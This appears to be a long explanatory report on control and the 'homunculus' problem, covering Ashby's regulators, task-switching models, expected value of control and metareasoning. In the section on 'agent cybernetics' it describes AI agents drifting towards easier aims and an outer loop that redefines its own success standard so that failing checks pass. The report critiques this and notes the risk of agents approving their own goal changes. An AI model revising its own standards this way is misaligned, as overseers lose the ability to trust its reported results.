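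The office example illustrates the proof. Suppose that on days that would otherwise be 5 degrees too warm, the air conditioner sometimes removes 4 degrees and sometimes stays off, so those days end either 1 or 5 degrees too warm. One of these results is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If the air conditioner always produced that result on such days, the year's temperatures would be more predictable, so the original mixture was not the best. If both responses led to the same temperature, mixing them would be harmless but unnecessary. In both cases, the best and simplest regulator has one response to that kind of day.

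"Model" here means only this correspondence between states and responses, so the plan in the table above is a model even though it sorts twelve kinds of day into three groups. The regulator does not need to contain a picture of the office and consult it.

Goals do not appear in the proof either. People decide which events count as good, and entropy does not depend on that decision, since an office that is always at 40 degrees has an entropy of zero. A good regulator could be an agent with goals or just a list of instructions.

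The theorem assumes that the response can depend on the system's actual state. A controller with access to only part of the state may need memory and inference to estimate the rest, which is another reason to make it more capable.

### An outer loop that can revise the goal

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas, under the name "agent cybernetics", to AI agents that use a language model to carry out long tasks. The position paper recommends designs and reports no experiments of its own. Its version of requisite variety omits Ashby's condition about repeated outcomes, so his table of five disturbances is a counterexample.

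Over a long task, an agent's original instructions can get lost among its notes, tool results and error messages, and the agent drifts towards an easier aim. The paper's inner loop is meant to prevent this. For a coding agent, it restates the original specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with what is finished, what remains and which requirements are failing. If the same requirements keep failing over a set number of checkpoints, the outer loop either reformulates the goal or calls in a human.

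Wang and colleagues attribute this design to Ashby, but in their version the outer loop can redraw the region within which the system is supposed to stay, whereas in the homeostat the bounds stay fixed and the settings change. The equivalent in the homeostat would be a switch that responded to a magnet at 50° by moving the relay's limit to 60°. The relay would open and the stepping would stop, with the magnet no closer to the centre.

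Letting an agent question its goal can save a lot of work, because a research question may turn out to make no sense. But the paper also describes an agent that is supposed to study the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning and ends up working on prompt-engineering benchmarks. The outer loop therefore has to distinguish a change of goal that the evidence supports from one that merely fits what the agent is already doing. A fixed rule can count failed checkpoints but cannot easily make that distinction, though a language model might be able to.

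Whether this satisfies the anti-homunculus principle depends on what the outer loop may do. Suppose that the invoice program must keep wrong payments below 1%, and that it has failed at five checkpoints in a row. The outer loop could respond in at least three ways:

- It could start comparing bank details as well as suppliers' names. This changes how the program works and leaves the goal alone, as in the homeostat.
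- It could stop and ask the firm whether 1% is realistic. A fixed rule is enough for this, and the judgement moves to the people whose goal it is.
- It could decide that a payment counts as wrong only if a supplier complains. The program might then pass its next checkpoint while making exactly the same mistakes.

The first two are compatible with the principle. The third gives an inner agent control over the standard by which it succeeds or fails. This can go wrong even if the agent has no selfish motive, because an easier standard removes the failures that triggered the revision. An agent with a goal of its own could use the same power deliberately.

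Wang and colleagues include some safeguards. An agent that works through typed commands must justify a changed goal against the original specification and get human approval for destructive commands, however confident it is. A research agent must give evidence for a new question and get "explicit confirmation" before adopting it, but the paper does not specify who confirms it. If a person does, the outer loop only makes proposals, and the principle can still hold. If the model that proposed the question can also approve it, the system contains a homunculus again. The paper says that such goal revision is still largely unimplemented, so builders can still decide who gives the approval.

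## Task switching: removing the executive from psychology

Psychologists' theories once included an inner agent, called the executive, that chose the mind's modes. Early research mostly studied people with frontal lobe damage, who often become impulsive or fail to adjust when a situation changes. Researchers inferred that the frontal cortex controls action and thought, and the idea of an executive became prominent after the cognitive revolution of the 1950s. In *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) describe the executive in those early models as a homunculus who pulls levers to regulate the systems below.

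A theory that relies on an inner executive may explain what a person controls, but not how. If a pedestrian steps into the road and a driver brakes, the explanation is that the executive replaced one action with another. This doesn't explain how the driver noticed the pedestrian, why the driver braked instead of carrying on, or why some drivers are slower than others. An executive that could notice the pedestrian and choose to brake would need most of the driver's own abilities.

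In 2000, Monsell and Driver gave psychologists a slogan: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" The idiots are processes too simple to need any intelligence, like the stupidest homunculi in Dennett's flow charts.

Many psychologists divided the executive into separate functions. Correlations between people's scores on different tests suggested at least three: switching between tasks, updating working memory, and inhibiting unwanted actions. But Verbruggen and colleagues argue that these functions often became smaller homunculi. Saying that someone stopped because of their "response inhibition" only redescribes their stopping.

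In the stop-signal task, for example, people press a key as quickly as they can whenever a shape appears, but on a minority of trials a tone signals that they shouldn't. Researchers use the results to estimate how long stopping takes, and they usually treat this estimate as the duration of an act of inhibition. But someone might be slow to stop because they were slow to hear the tone. Verbruggen and colleagues admit that they made the same assumption in some of their earlier work.

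They propose to explain the control of action with three basic processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. Selection works much as in the drift-diffusion model, except that each possible action has its own running total of evidence and its own threshold. Suppose a person sees a carrot and a bag of crisps. Evidence for eating the carrot rises by 5 units every 100 milliseconds (ms), evidence for eating the crisps rises by 4, and both thresholds are 20. The person chooses the carrot, because its total reaches the threshold after 400 ms, while the total for the crisps would take 500 ms. If the threshold for the crisps were 12, the person would choose them after 300 ms.

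This race doesn't require anything to weigh up the two snacks, but something has to set the thresholds. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute this to task rules held in memory, to preparation, and to processes that adjust the settings after a poor outcome. They recognise that each of these could become another homunculus unless somebody specifies how it works. Task switching has become one of the main areas in which psychologists try to do so.

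### A task-switching experiment

In a typical experiment, people see one digit at a time and press a left or right key. Sometimes they judge whether the digit is odd or even, and sometimes whether it is smaller or larger than 5, depending on the colour of a cue. The task is a mode in this report's sense because people know throughout that 7 is both odd and larger than 5, and the cue changes only which of these facts they respond to.

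*An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects* (Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind that Schmidt and Liefooghe published in 2016. People saw a digit from 1 to 9, excluding 5, and judged either whether it was odd or even or whether it was smaller or larger than 5. The color of a cue indicated which judgment to make. Blue and red might mean odd or even, while green and yellow meant smaller or larger. The cue came 200 ms before the digit, and the next cue came 500 ms after the response. People always pressed the left key for "smaller" and the right key for "larger". Half of them also pressed left for "odd", so for them a 7 required the left key after a blue cue and the right key after a green one.

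People are slower when the task changes than when it stays the same, and the difference is called the switch cost. In a computer simulation that Schmidt and colleagues fitted to the results, the switch cost was 196 processing cycles, each roughly equivalent to a millisecond. The effect of repeating a key press in the human data may help explain this cost. Pressing the same key as on the previous trial made people 97 ms faster when the task stayed the same but 37 ms slower when it changed.

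More time to prepare reduces the switch cost but usually does not eliminate it. *A Small Platoon of Idiots Have Been Allowed to Flourish* (Longman, 2020) summarises a series of experiments in which the cost shrank as the gap between cue and digits grew, but was still statistically significant when people had 1,420 ms to prepare. Psychologists call the remaining cost the residual switch cost.

There are two traditional explanations of the switch cost. According to the reconfiguration account, the mind has to be reprogrammed for the new task, and the switch cost reflects the time this takes. According to the inertia account, the old task's settings persist and compete with the new ones. The reconfiguration account raises the question of who or what does the reprogramming, and some versions also include a detector for task changes.

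Both accounts have to allow for the possibility that some of the apparent effect of switching is really a benefit of repetition. A cue can repeat only if the task stays the same, and people process a repeated cue faster. A repeated digit also needs the same key as before if the task stays the same, but may need the other key if the task changes.

### PEP: switching tasks by retrieving memories

Schmidt and colleagues built their simulation, the Parallel Episodic Processing (PEP) model, around this possibility. It is a neural network that stores every trial as a separate memory. It works as follows:

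1. Before the first trial, the model stores eight memories that represent the instructions. Four link a colour to a task, such as blue to odd-or-even, and four link a decision to a key, such as "odd" to left. Fixed connections already represent facts such as that 7 is odd.
2. A cue appears and activates the memories that contain its colour. These activate a "goal node" for one of the tasks.
3. The goal node makes the two relevant decisions more sensitive to input. With the odd-or-even goal active, a 7 activates "odd" quickly and "larger than 5" only slowly.
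4. Once a goal is active enough, the search based on the cue weakens and the search based on the digit strengthens. Memories of the digit and of the decision then activate a key.
5. The model responds when a key's activation crosses a threshold. The number of cycles this takes is the simulated response time.
6. The model stores a new memory of the cue, digit, goal, decision and key. Retrieval weakens older memories, so the most recent ones have the most influence.

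The model follows these steps on every trial and never checks whether the task has changed. It is slower after a change because its latest memory is less useful. The table shows average simulated times for some trials that might follow a blue 3, where the correct response was "odd" (left key).

| Next trial | What repeats | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 3: odd, left | Everything | 505 |
| Blue 2: even, right | Cue and task | 671 |
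| Red 2: even, right | Task only | 809 |
| Green 6: larger, right | Nothing | 905 |
| Green 2: smaller, left | Key only | 936 |

The last two rows show that repetition can also hurt performance. The latest memory links the left key to "odd", which is unhelpful when the key now means "smaller".

Comparing the red 2 with the green 6 isolates the effect of changing the task. Both have a new cue, digit, decision and key, but only the green 6 changes the task, and it takes 96 cycles longer. When Schmidt and colleagues reran the simulation with the two goal nodes made equally active between trials, this difference fell by 91%, to 8.5 cycles. Nearly all of it had come from activity left over from the previous goal, which they call goal inertia.

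PEP reproduces several other findings. It is slower when the two tasks require different keys for the same digit (849 cycles) than when they require the same key (801), because the digit retrieves memories from both tasks. As in people, the switch cost is larger for the digits that need different keys. Pressing the same key twice helps PEP much more when the task stays the same (130 cycles) than when it changes (23). However, the people in the experiment were slower when they repeated a key after a change of task. PEP also makes far too many errors (29%) when the digit repeats but the task and the correct key change.

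A model with this many adjustable parameters might be able to fit almost any results. To check, Schmidt and colleagues reversed the human results, making the fast conditions slow and the slow ones fast, and used an evolutionary search to find parameters that would fit. After 1,000 new candidates, the best set only made the differences nearly disappear. PEP's agreement with the direction of the real effects is therefore better evidence than a good fit alone would be.

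Some rival models were also run on the same experiment. In Gilbert and Shallice's model, which relies on inertia, nearly the whole switch cost came from the change of task, and the model predicted no benefit from seeing the same cue twice. CARIS normally includes some carry-over from the previous task's settings, but fitting set this to zero. These comparisons favour PEP somewhat, because it was designed with cue repetitions in mind.

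A goal node in PEP represents the current task. Nothing in the model tries out other ways of keeping that node active or prefers one task to the other, so these "goals" are not the model's own. In this report's terms, the node is part of a mode. The cue sets the mode through the stored memories, and the experimenter decides which colour should mean which task.

### How much control is left

*Journal of Cognition* published PEP with five commentaries, several of them by psychologists who study task control. The most basic disagreement is about whether PEP removes reconfiguration or explains it. In *PEP Does Not Dispense with but Implements Task-Set Reconfiguration* (2020), Monsell and McLaren argue that reconfiguration occurs in the model when a cue activates a goal node and the node changes how the model responds to digits. They argue that reconfiguration doesn't have to be a separate stage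 or need a detector for changes of task.

This criticism is right about the mechanism, but it does not put a homunculus back into PEP. If a colour retrieves a memory and the memory activates a node, psychologists can call that process reconfiguration without assuming an inner agent. In their reply, *Erasing the Homunculus as an Ongoing Mission*, Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020) largely accept that this part of the dispute is about labels.

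A more substantial dispute is over how much of the switch cost comes from repetition. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that most of it does, but in their own simulation repetition accounts for only just over half, since 96 of the 196 cycles remain when only the task can repeat. Koch and Lavric (2020), in *Has "Erasing" Made Things Clearer?*, point out that much of the repetition effect comes from repeated cues, which an experimenter can easily avoid by using several cues for each task. Without repeated cues, a larger share of the switch cost comes from changing task. Many experiments have avoided them and still found substantial switch costs.

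Koch and Lavric also cite recordings of electrical activity in the brain. These differ between switch and repeat trials about half a second after the cue, before any digit has appeared, and in at least several studies the cue never repeated, so repetition cannot explain the difference. Goal nodes could also behave differently before the digit arrives, so the difference does not imply an inner agent.

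Longman's evidence comes from eye movements. In his experiments with colleagues, three digits appeared at the corners of an invisible triangle, and each of three tasks always applied to the digit at one corner. One task might be to judge whether the top digit was odd or even. People could use the time after the cue to look at the right corner. When the task had changed, they were slower to look there, and if they looked at a wrong corner, it was much more likely to be the one they had needed for the previous task. Longman and his colleagues called this attentional inertia, and it persisted even when people had 1,420 ms to prepare.

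Two variations make the result harder for PEP to explain. In one, the task never changed and the cue indicated only which digit to judge. The delay and the inertia disappeared at the longer intervals. In the other, the task could change, but the cue explicitly indicated the digit's position, and this eliminated both effects. Longman argues that PEP predicts the same benefit from a repeated position in every version, so under PEP it should not matter whether the cue refers to a task or a place.

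Schmidt and colleagues reply that the inertia is compatible with the lingering goals in their account. Retrieving "where to look" from a cue is probably much faster than retrieving both a task and the position that goes with it, so an explicit cue could remove the effect. This is plausible, but they have not simulated it. PEP does not model eye movements, and they concede that it does not yet specify a goal in more detail than "do Task X".

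Another of Longman's experiments let people decide when they were ready. They kept their eyes on the cue, and the digits appeared as soon as they looked away. In the slowest quarter of trials, people took 1,134 ms on average to look away, and they no longer tended to look at the previous task's digit, although a switch cost remained. Longman infers that they were actively preparing and monitoring whether they had finished, and he thinks PEP would need a homunculus to do either.

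The experiment shows that PEP is incomplete, but monitoring need not involve a homunculus. A fixed rule could move the eyes once the goal node's activity passed a certain level, much as controller A compares its alarm with 0.6. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would reproduce these results. It would also have to explain why people do not always prepare equally well.

Monsell and McLaren argue this last point further. People often don't have to prepare before the digit appears, and the benefit of extra preparation time sometimes disappears when an experiment gives them little reason to prepare. They also seem to prepare more fully when they expect a change of task. PEP treats every cue alike, so it would need a further level that monitors and adjusts how hard the system prepares.

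A second example comes from an experiment with only four digits. Some people were told to memorise what to press for each combination of cue and digit, without thinking about tasks, and others discovered this method for themselves. Those who used it had very small switch costs and gained nothing from extra time to prepare. People given the usual instructions showed the usual pattern, even though the cues and digits came in the same order.

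Schmidt and colleagues suggest that PEP could store the combinations as its instructions. That would explain how people who were told to use the method could follow it, but not how the others came to adopt it. When a system changes its own method for doing a task, it changes mode at a higher level, where the cue does not determine the mode.

The reply also rejects Koch and Lavric's impression that PEP is part of a mission against cognitive control. It states with confidence that "cognitive control is involved when switching tasks", but argues that the size of the switch cost is a poor measure of it. PEP's simulations have not varied the preparation time, and the reply argues that nobody yet knows what a good fit would look like, because extra time might reduce the effects of repetition, the cost of changing task, or both. An experiment that varied the preparation time and controlled for every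 kind of repetition could settle this.

### Gates that learn from reward

PEP starts with memories that link each cue to a task. A person in a new situation often has to learn which events should change the task at all. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, reviews a family of models in which the brain learns this by operating gates on working memory, the small store that keeps information available for use. One is the model that Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly developed, which divides the work between the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. In outline:

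1. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep the current task setting active after the cue has gone.
2. Most of the time, the basal ganglia hold back the circuit that would replace it. The gate is closed, and distracting events leave the setting alone.
3. When the basal ganglia stop holding the circuit back, the gate opens and new information replaces the old setting.
4. The stored setting strengthens the responses that suit it, so that "odd" beats "larger than 5" in the competition to control the hand.
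5. If the outcome is better than predicted, a dopamine signal makes the gate more likely to open in similar circumstances. If it is worse, the signal makes this less likely.

The circuit resembles one the brain uses to select movements. In Badre's account, gating also controls when a stored setting affects behaviour, so a person can keep an instruction in mind without acting on it yet.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how reward can train a gate. Suppose that the system estimates the reward from opening the gate for each kind of event, and opens it if the estimate is at least 0.5. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. After each trial, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reward:

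new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (reward − old estimate).

The estimates for a coloured cue and an irrelevant noise both start at 0.5. Opening the gate for the colour stores the right task and leads to a correct response, so the colour's estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and after another success to 0.68. Opening it for the noise overwrites the task and leads to an error, so the noise's estimate falls to 0.4. From then on the gate opens for the colour and stays shut for the noise, although no part of the system has understood the instructions.

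This rule is too simple to be reliable. If the person pressed the wrong key after the first coloured cue, the estimate for that cue would fall to 0.4 and the gate would never open for it again. A working system has to open its gates occasionally even when the estimate is low, which brings back some of the wasteful trial and error of Ashby's homeostat. The published model learns in a more elaborate way.

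A trained gate, like controller B, is only as good as the reward that trained it. A gate rewarded only for speed might learn to stay on one task and ignore cues to switch to a slower one. This would look like a preference for the faster task, even if the trained gate only compared numbers.

Badre describes experiments in which people carried a learned gating policy over to a new task where it did not fit, and worked inefficiently as a result. This happened whether or not the two tasks shared the same images or rules. So people learn when to update their working memory separately from what to put in it. The experiments are good evidence for gating policies but weaker evidence for the specific circuit, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

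### Four neurons that control a memory

*Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, from August 2026, attempts to build a controller entirely out of simulated neurons. Its subject is the control of memory in an artificial language rather than switching between tasks. The network reads one word at a time and stores what it learns about each person or thing as a separate bundle of attributes. Four control neurons set how the memory works:

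- The novelty neuron helps an unused bundle to store new information.
- The existing-memory neuron favours bundles that are already in use.
- The ambiguity neuron delays retrieval when several bundles fit.
- The suppression neuron clears the active memory, for instance at the end of a sentence.

The four modes inhibit one another, so only one is active at a time. Suppose the network has stored a big cat and a big dog, and then reads "big". The bundles for both animals become active in a part of the network that allows several at once. Their combined activity drives the ambiguity neuron, which stops the network from settling on either animal. When the network reads "dog", one bundle fits better, so the ambiguity neuron stops firing and retrieval goes ahead. A threshold and some inhibition make the network wait for the next word, although a human reader who waited in the same way might seem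 to be exercising judgement.

The full network scored above 95% on each of 14 tests. The researchers then disconnected one part at a time to see which were necessary. Without the ambiguity neuron, the network could no longer tell two similar things apart. Without suppression it merged separate memories, and without the novelty neuron it failed every test. Disconnecting the existing-memory neuron made no difference, so it may have no function in these tests.

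The paper offers this circuit as its answer to Monsell and Driver's complaint about neural tissue. It also answers a second complaint, that the brain has no central commander, by pointing out that the four neurons cannot control anything alone. The memory neurons and their connections do most of the detecting of novelty or ambiguity, and the control neurons respond to the result.

The network is only weak evidence about the brain, since the researchers tuned its parameters by hand and say the chosen values probably fit the tested sentence patterns too closely. They present the network as a proof of concept and do not think the brain has a single neuron for ambiguity.

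Whoever writes the input also makes some of the decisions for the network. They mark the end of a thought with a full stop, which directly switches on the suppression neuron, and they mark a character as new with an equivalent of "a" rather than "the", which switches on the novelty neuron. The network can detect novelty without this marker, and one test requires it to, but it has no comparable way to determine when to clear its memory. After clearing, it also needs new input before it can retrieve a different bundle, so it cannot yet search its memory unprompted.

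### Where the task comes from

Each of these models explains how a system changes mode once something else has settled what the modes are for. In PEP, the experimenter supplies the two tasks and the meanings of the colours. A real participant has to turn a few sentences of instructions into something like PEP's eight memories, but the model is given those memories at the start. The gating models can learn which cues matter, but they learn from a reward that someone or something else defines. The bundle network gets its sentences and some of its control signals from its designers.

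Badre gives an everyday example of what is missing. Two parents are discussing a surprise present for their child when one realises that the child might overhear and starts texting the other, who is sitting on the same couch. No cue prompts the switch. The parent has to work out what the child might hear, care about keeping the secret, and see that texting would help. Gates could hold the new plan in place and keep habit from overriding it, but they do not explain why the parent formed it. Badre deliberately leaves this link between knowledge of the world and the control of action out of the review.

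Psychologists can study part of the problem by letting people choose which task to do on each trial. Schmidt and colleagues list these voluntary switching experiments among the cases where top-down control may still be needed. They suggest that PEP could handle expectations about the next task by learning which goals tend to follow one another. That might account for a habit of alternating between tasks, but it would not explain why someone breaks the habit because they are bored with one of the tasks.

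None of this is evidence for an executive with goals of its own, and positing one would leave the same questions open. But people clearly have goals, and a complete theory has to explain how those goals affect the choice of mode without assigning them to an inner agent. One candidate is the expected value of control, a theory in which the amount of effort put into a task depends on a calculation of benefits and drawbacks.

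## The cost of deciding how to decide

The expected value of control is a formula for choosing which task to put mental effort into, and how much. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, illustrate it with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as GREEN in red print and must name the colour of the print. Reading is automatic, so without instructions people read the word. Naming the colour takes control, which in their model is a signal that strengthens the path from colour to speech.

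The formula gives each possible signal a value:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

- The signal has an identity, such as "name the colour" or "read the word", and an intensity.
- The state is the current situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation.
- Pr(outcome | signal, state) is the probability of an outcome, such as a correct answer, given that signal in that state.
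- Value(outcome) is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest EVC available afterwards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the future counts.
- Cost(signal) is the cost of the effort itself, which rises with the signal's intensity.

The Σ means multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding the results. The controller does this for every candidate signal and sends the one with the highest total. A stronger signal makes a correct answer more likely but has a higher cost, so the best signal is just strong enough for the task. Shenhav and colleagues include the cost because people tend to avoid mentally demanding tasks and sometimes give up a reward to do so.

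### Evidence for the formula

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) uses the theory to explain when people override a habit. In one experiment it reviews, people learned which symbols went with which currencies and which actions earned each currency. After this kind of training, seeing a symbol makes people favour the action that earns the matching currency. The experimenters then cut the value of one currency from 1 to 0, raised another from 1 to 2 and left a third at 1. The symbol for the worthless currency had significantly less influence than before, but the symbol for the doubled currency had no more influence than the one for the unchanged currency.

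According to Eder and Dignath, suppressing the habit is worth the effort only when what it earns is worthless, not when it earns a currency that has doubled in value. They also suggest that bad outcomes trigger control more strongly than good ones, which the formula does not include.

In their own experiments, the rewards were two lemonades, and the researchers made one taste bad. When people had to drink what they earned straight after each block of the test, the symbol for the bad lemonade lost its influence. When they took the lemonade home in bottles, the influence disappeared in the first block but returned in the second. The theory can explain this if people discount an unpleasant drink they will have later.

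Eder and Dignath admit that they applied the theory after they knew the results. A stricter test would make control require more effort, for example with a more demanding task. If the theory is right, the symbol for a worthless reward should then regain its influence.

Shenhav and colleagues place the controller in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Some of their best evidence comes from patients who had surgery there. People are usually faster on a conflicting trial when the previous trial was also conflicting than when it was easy, as if the earlier conflict had made them try harder. In a 2012 study by Sheth and colleagues, the operation abolished this difference.

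Other evidence is more ambiguous. Brain scans show more activity in the region when a conflicting trial follows an easy one, whereas recordings from single neurons show more when a conflicting trial follows another conflicting trial. Shenhav and colleagues think both patterns fit their theory, because the region both detects the need for control and sets how much to send. But a theory that fits opposite results gets little support from either. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers still have no consensus on what the region does.

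The formula could be right even if the brain does the calculation somewhere else. There is also good evidence that people adjust how they decide. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes one newly claimed control mechanism, but accepts that people can change how certain they must be before they choose.

### When comparing costs more than it gains

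Suppose that success at a task is worth 10 and failure is worth nothing. Low effort succeeds 60% of the time and costs 1, while high effort succeeds 90% of the time and costs 3. Their net values are:

- low effort: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5
- high effort: 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

High effort scores higher under the formula. But if making the comparison reduces the result by 2, a system that compares and then chooses high effort ends up with only 4, which is less than it would have got by choosing low effort without comparing.

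The system could avoid this mistake by first deciding whether to compare. But it cannot determine that comparing would gain only 1 without working out both values, which is the calculation this step was meant to avoid. It could make a rough estimate instead, but that would also lower its payoff. If the estimate lowers the payoff by 0.5, a system that estimates, decides not to compare and chooses low effort gets 4.5, which is still less than 5. The system would then also have to decide whether to make the estimate.

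This regress differs from Ryle's, in which nobody could ever begin to act. Here the system can stop at any point and act, but it needs a good reason to stop at one point rather than another. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) frames the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop, as people do in daily life. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, considers the same regress while questioning the common assumption that whoever optimises is rational.

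### Estimating the value of one more step

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with its own value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. A system should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise take the action that currently looks best.

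The improvement has to be an average because the system does not yet know what it will find out. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. High effort succeeds 90% of the time on both, but low effort succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. The rewards and the penalties for effort are the same as before, and comparing reveals whether the task is easy or hard.

| Policy | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
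|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Always high effort | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Compare first, at a cost of 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Before subtracting the cost of comparing, the system would average 7, because it would choose low effort for easy tasks and high effort for hard ones. This is 1 better than always choosing high effort. Comparing costs 2, so its net value is 1 − 2 = −1, and the system should not do it. If comparing cost only 0.5, its net value would be +0.5, and the system should compare.

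Calculating the exact value of a computation requires knowing how common hard tasks are and how often each kind of effort succeeds. If the system must work this out before every decision, calculating the value of a comparison may take more computation than the comparison itself. Calculating the exact value therefore does not end the regress of deciding how to decide.

Russell and Wefald's approximations end the regress because the system estimates the value of each step with a fixed method that takes little computation, without first working out whether the estimate is worth making. Their main simplification is to value each step as if it were the last one before acting. *Selecting Computations* (2014) calls this the myopic policy and proves that whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy would too. The myopic policy therefore never computes for too long, but it may stop too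 early.

For example, suppose a safe option is worth 6, and a risky one is worth 10 if two conditions hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, and checking one subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. The risky option is worth 2.5 on average, which rises only to 5 if a check shows that one condition holds. A single check therefore cannot change the decision, so the myopic policy makes no checks and takes the safe option.

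A better policy checks the first condition and, if it holds, checks the second. Both hold a quarter of the time, and the system then gains 4 by switching to the risky option, for an average gain of 1. The checks subtract 0.3 on average, because the system makes the second one only half the time. This policy is therefore 0.7 better than stopping at once.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) calls the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Even so, Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello easily beat the standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage probably came from better choices about which positions to examine. This is good evidence that estimates that take little computation can be worthwhile in a game, where the program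 can repeat similar calculations many times. It is less clear that they would be worthwhile for a controller with unfamiliar tasks.

### Lipman's fixed point

Economists face a version of the same problem when they explain imperfect choices by assuming that thinking takes effort and that people use the best procedure given that effort. If choosing an action is too hard to do perfectly, choosing a procedure may be too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that this kind of model can still be consistent.

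One of Lipman's examples is a choice between $100 and a prize that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Someone looking at the number has all the information they need but may not know what it implies. He treats this as uncertainty about the world, so the person thinks both answers are possible even though one is mathematically impossible.

Besides taking the $100 or the prize, the person could try to find out whether the number is prime. If they are unsure how hard that would be, they could buy a book of algorithms, but they might not know whether the book would help. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which brings new options for resolving it.

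Lipman asks whether this process can ever produce a complete list, one that already includes every available way of investigating the options on it. He proves that such a list exists and calls it a fixed point, because investigating its options would add nothing new. An ordinary infinite series of levels may not reach it, because a procedure that takes one computation from every level belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the series beyond the first infinity until nothing new appears. The ordinary series is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses a limited amount of information, and the number of steps is also limited, as is the case for a real machine with a deadline.

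Once the list is complete, Lipman assumes that the person picks whatever looks best to them. They may be badly wrong, but there is no further procedure for them to consider. His proof also assumes that:

- each option already looks better or worse to the person before they think about it;
- adding new options to the list does not change how the old ones look;
- there is a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can depend on, although this limit may be infinite.

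The economist, not the person, goes through the infinite series to describe the person's situation. The proof includes no practical method for constructing the list. Lipman also points out that no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

His result answers the charge that the economist's model is inconsistent, but it does little to help someone building a controller. In the model, finding the option that looks best takes no computation. A machine would have to search an enormous list for it, and the regress began with the computation this search requires.

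### Choosing the program in advance

A designer can also end the regress by doing the comparison before the system runs. Russell and Subramanian recommend this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They point out that a program might find the right chess move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that chose the best combination of thinking and moving every time would avoid this, but working out that combination also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

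They therefore suggest looking for the best *program*. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Designers control programs rather than individual thoughts or moves, so some program can always meet this standard. The best program overall may still sometimes waste effort on an easy decision.

In the example with easy and hard tasks, a designer choosing among the three policies would pick "always high effort", which averages 6. Suppose the designer spends 500 units of effort on this analysis and the program then handles 1,000 tasks. The analysis takes 0.5 units per task, and the program gains 1.5 per task over always choosing low effort. A system that repeated the analysis for every task would spend 500 units on each one, far more than it could gain.

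This solution assumes that the designer knows what the machine can do, what kinds of tasks it will face and how to score the results. If only one task in ten turns out to be hard, always choosing low effort averages 7.3, but the program will still choose high effort and average 6. The solution also leaves the designer's own effort out of the program's score.

Choosing the program in advance takes the regress out of the running system, but the designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can find the best program for a simple class of machines. Most designers will have to stop searching without such a proof.

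Bounded optimality also allows a controller that weighs benefits and drawbacks. If comparing subtracts only 0.5 from the result, comparing first is the best of the three policies, with an average of 6.5. Whether the best program contains such a controller depends on the machine and the tasks.

### What another layer cannot fix

When a controller makes poor choices, its designer may want to add a second one to supervise it. The August 2026 paper *LLM Capability Limits* proves a limit on what extra reasoning can achieve.

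The paper separates what a system could ever do with its information and tools from what it can do within a fixed budget of time, memory or computation. More reasoning can narrow the gap between them. But if two situations look identical to the system and require opposite responses, more reasoning cannot help it tell them apart. If the situations are equally common, the system will respond correctly to them no more than half the time.

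In the invoice program, a controller that reads only the alarm cannot tell a misspelt name from a fraud if both produce 0.7. A second controller could decide how long the first should process that number, and a third could decide whether to run the second, but none of them could identify the fraud. To do that, the program needs new information, such as the supplier's bank details.

New information can also make a system worse if its budget stays the same. In the paper's example, the right answer is 1 if two random digits differ and 0 if they match. A system that sees only the first digit can always answer 0 and be right half the time. A system that sees both digits could in principle always be right, but if the only rule it can run within its budget gives the opposite of the correct answer, it will always be wrong. This example is deliberately extreme, but a real program could have a milder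 version of the problem if reading bank details left it too little time to compare prices.

These results are mathematical, so they do not show how close any particular language model is to its limit. But they give designers a reason to check whether a controller lacks information or thinking time before adding another layer. The paper proposes valuing each change to a system by what the change achieves now and makes possible later, but estimating that value also takes time and computation.

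### Whose goal does the controller pursue?

Eder and Dignath argue that the expected value of control avoids a homunculus. They contrast it with theories in which a higher system steps in when a habit goes wrong, because those theories do not explain what controls the higher system. In the theory they prefer, the controller only has to compare numbers, and a published simulation makes the choice by accumulating evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model. This answers the explanatory claim well, but a controller we can explain may still have a goal, as controller D does.

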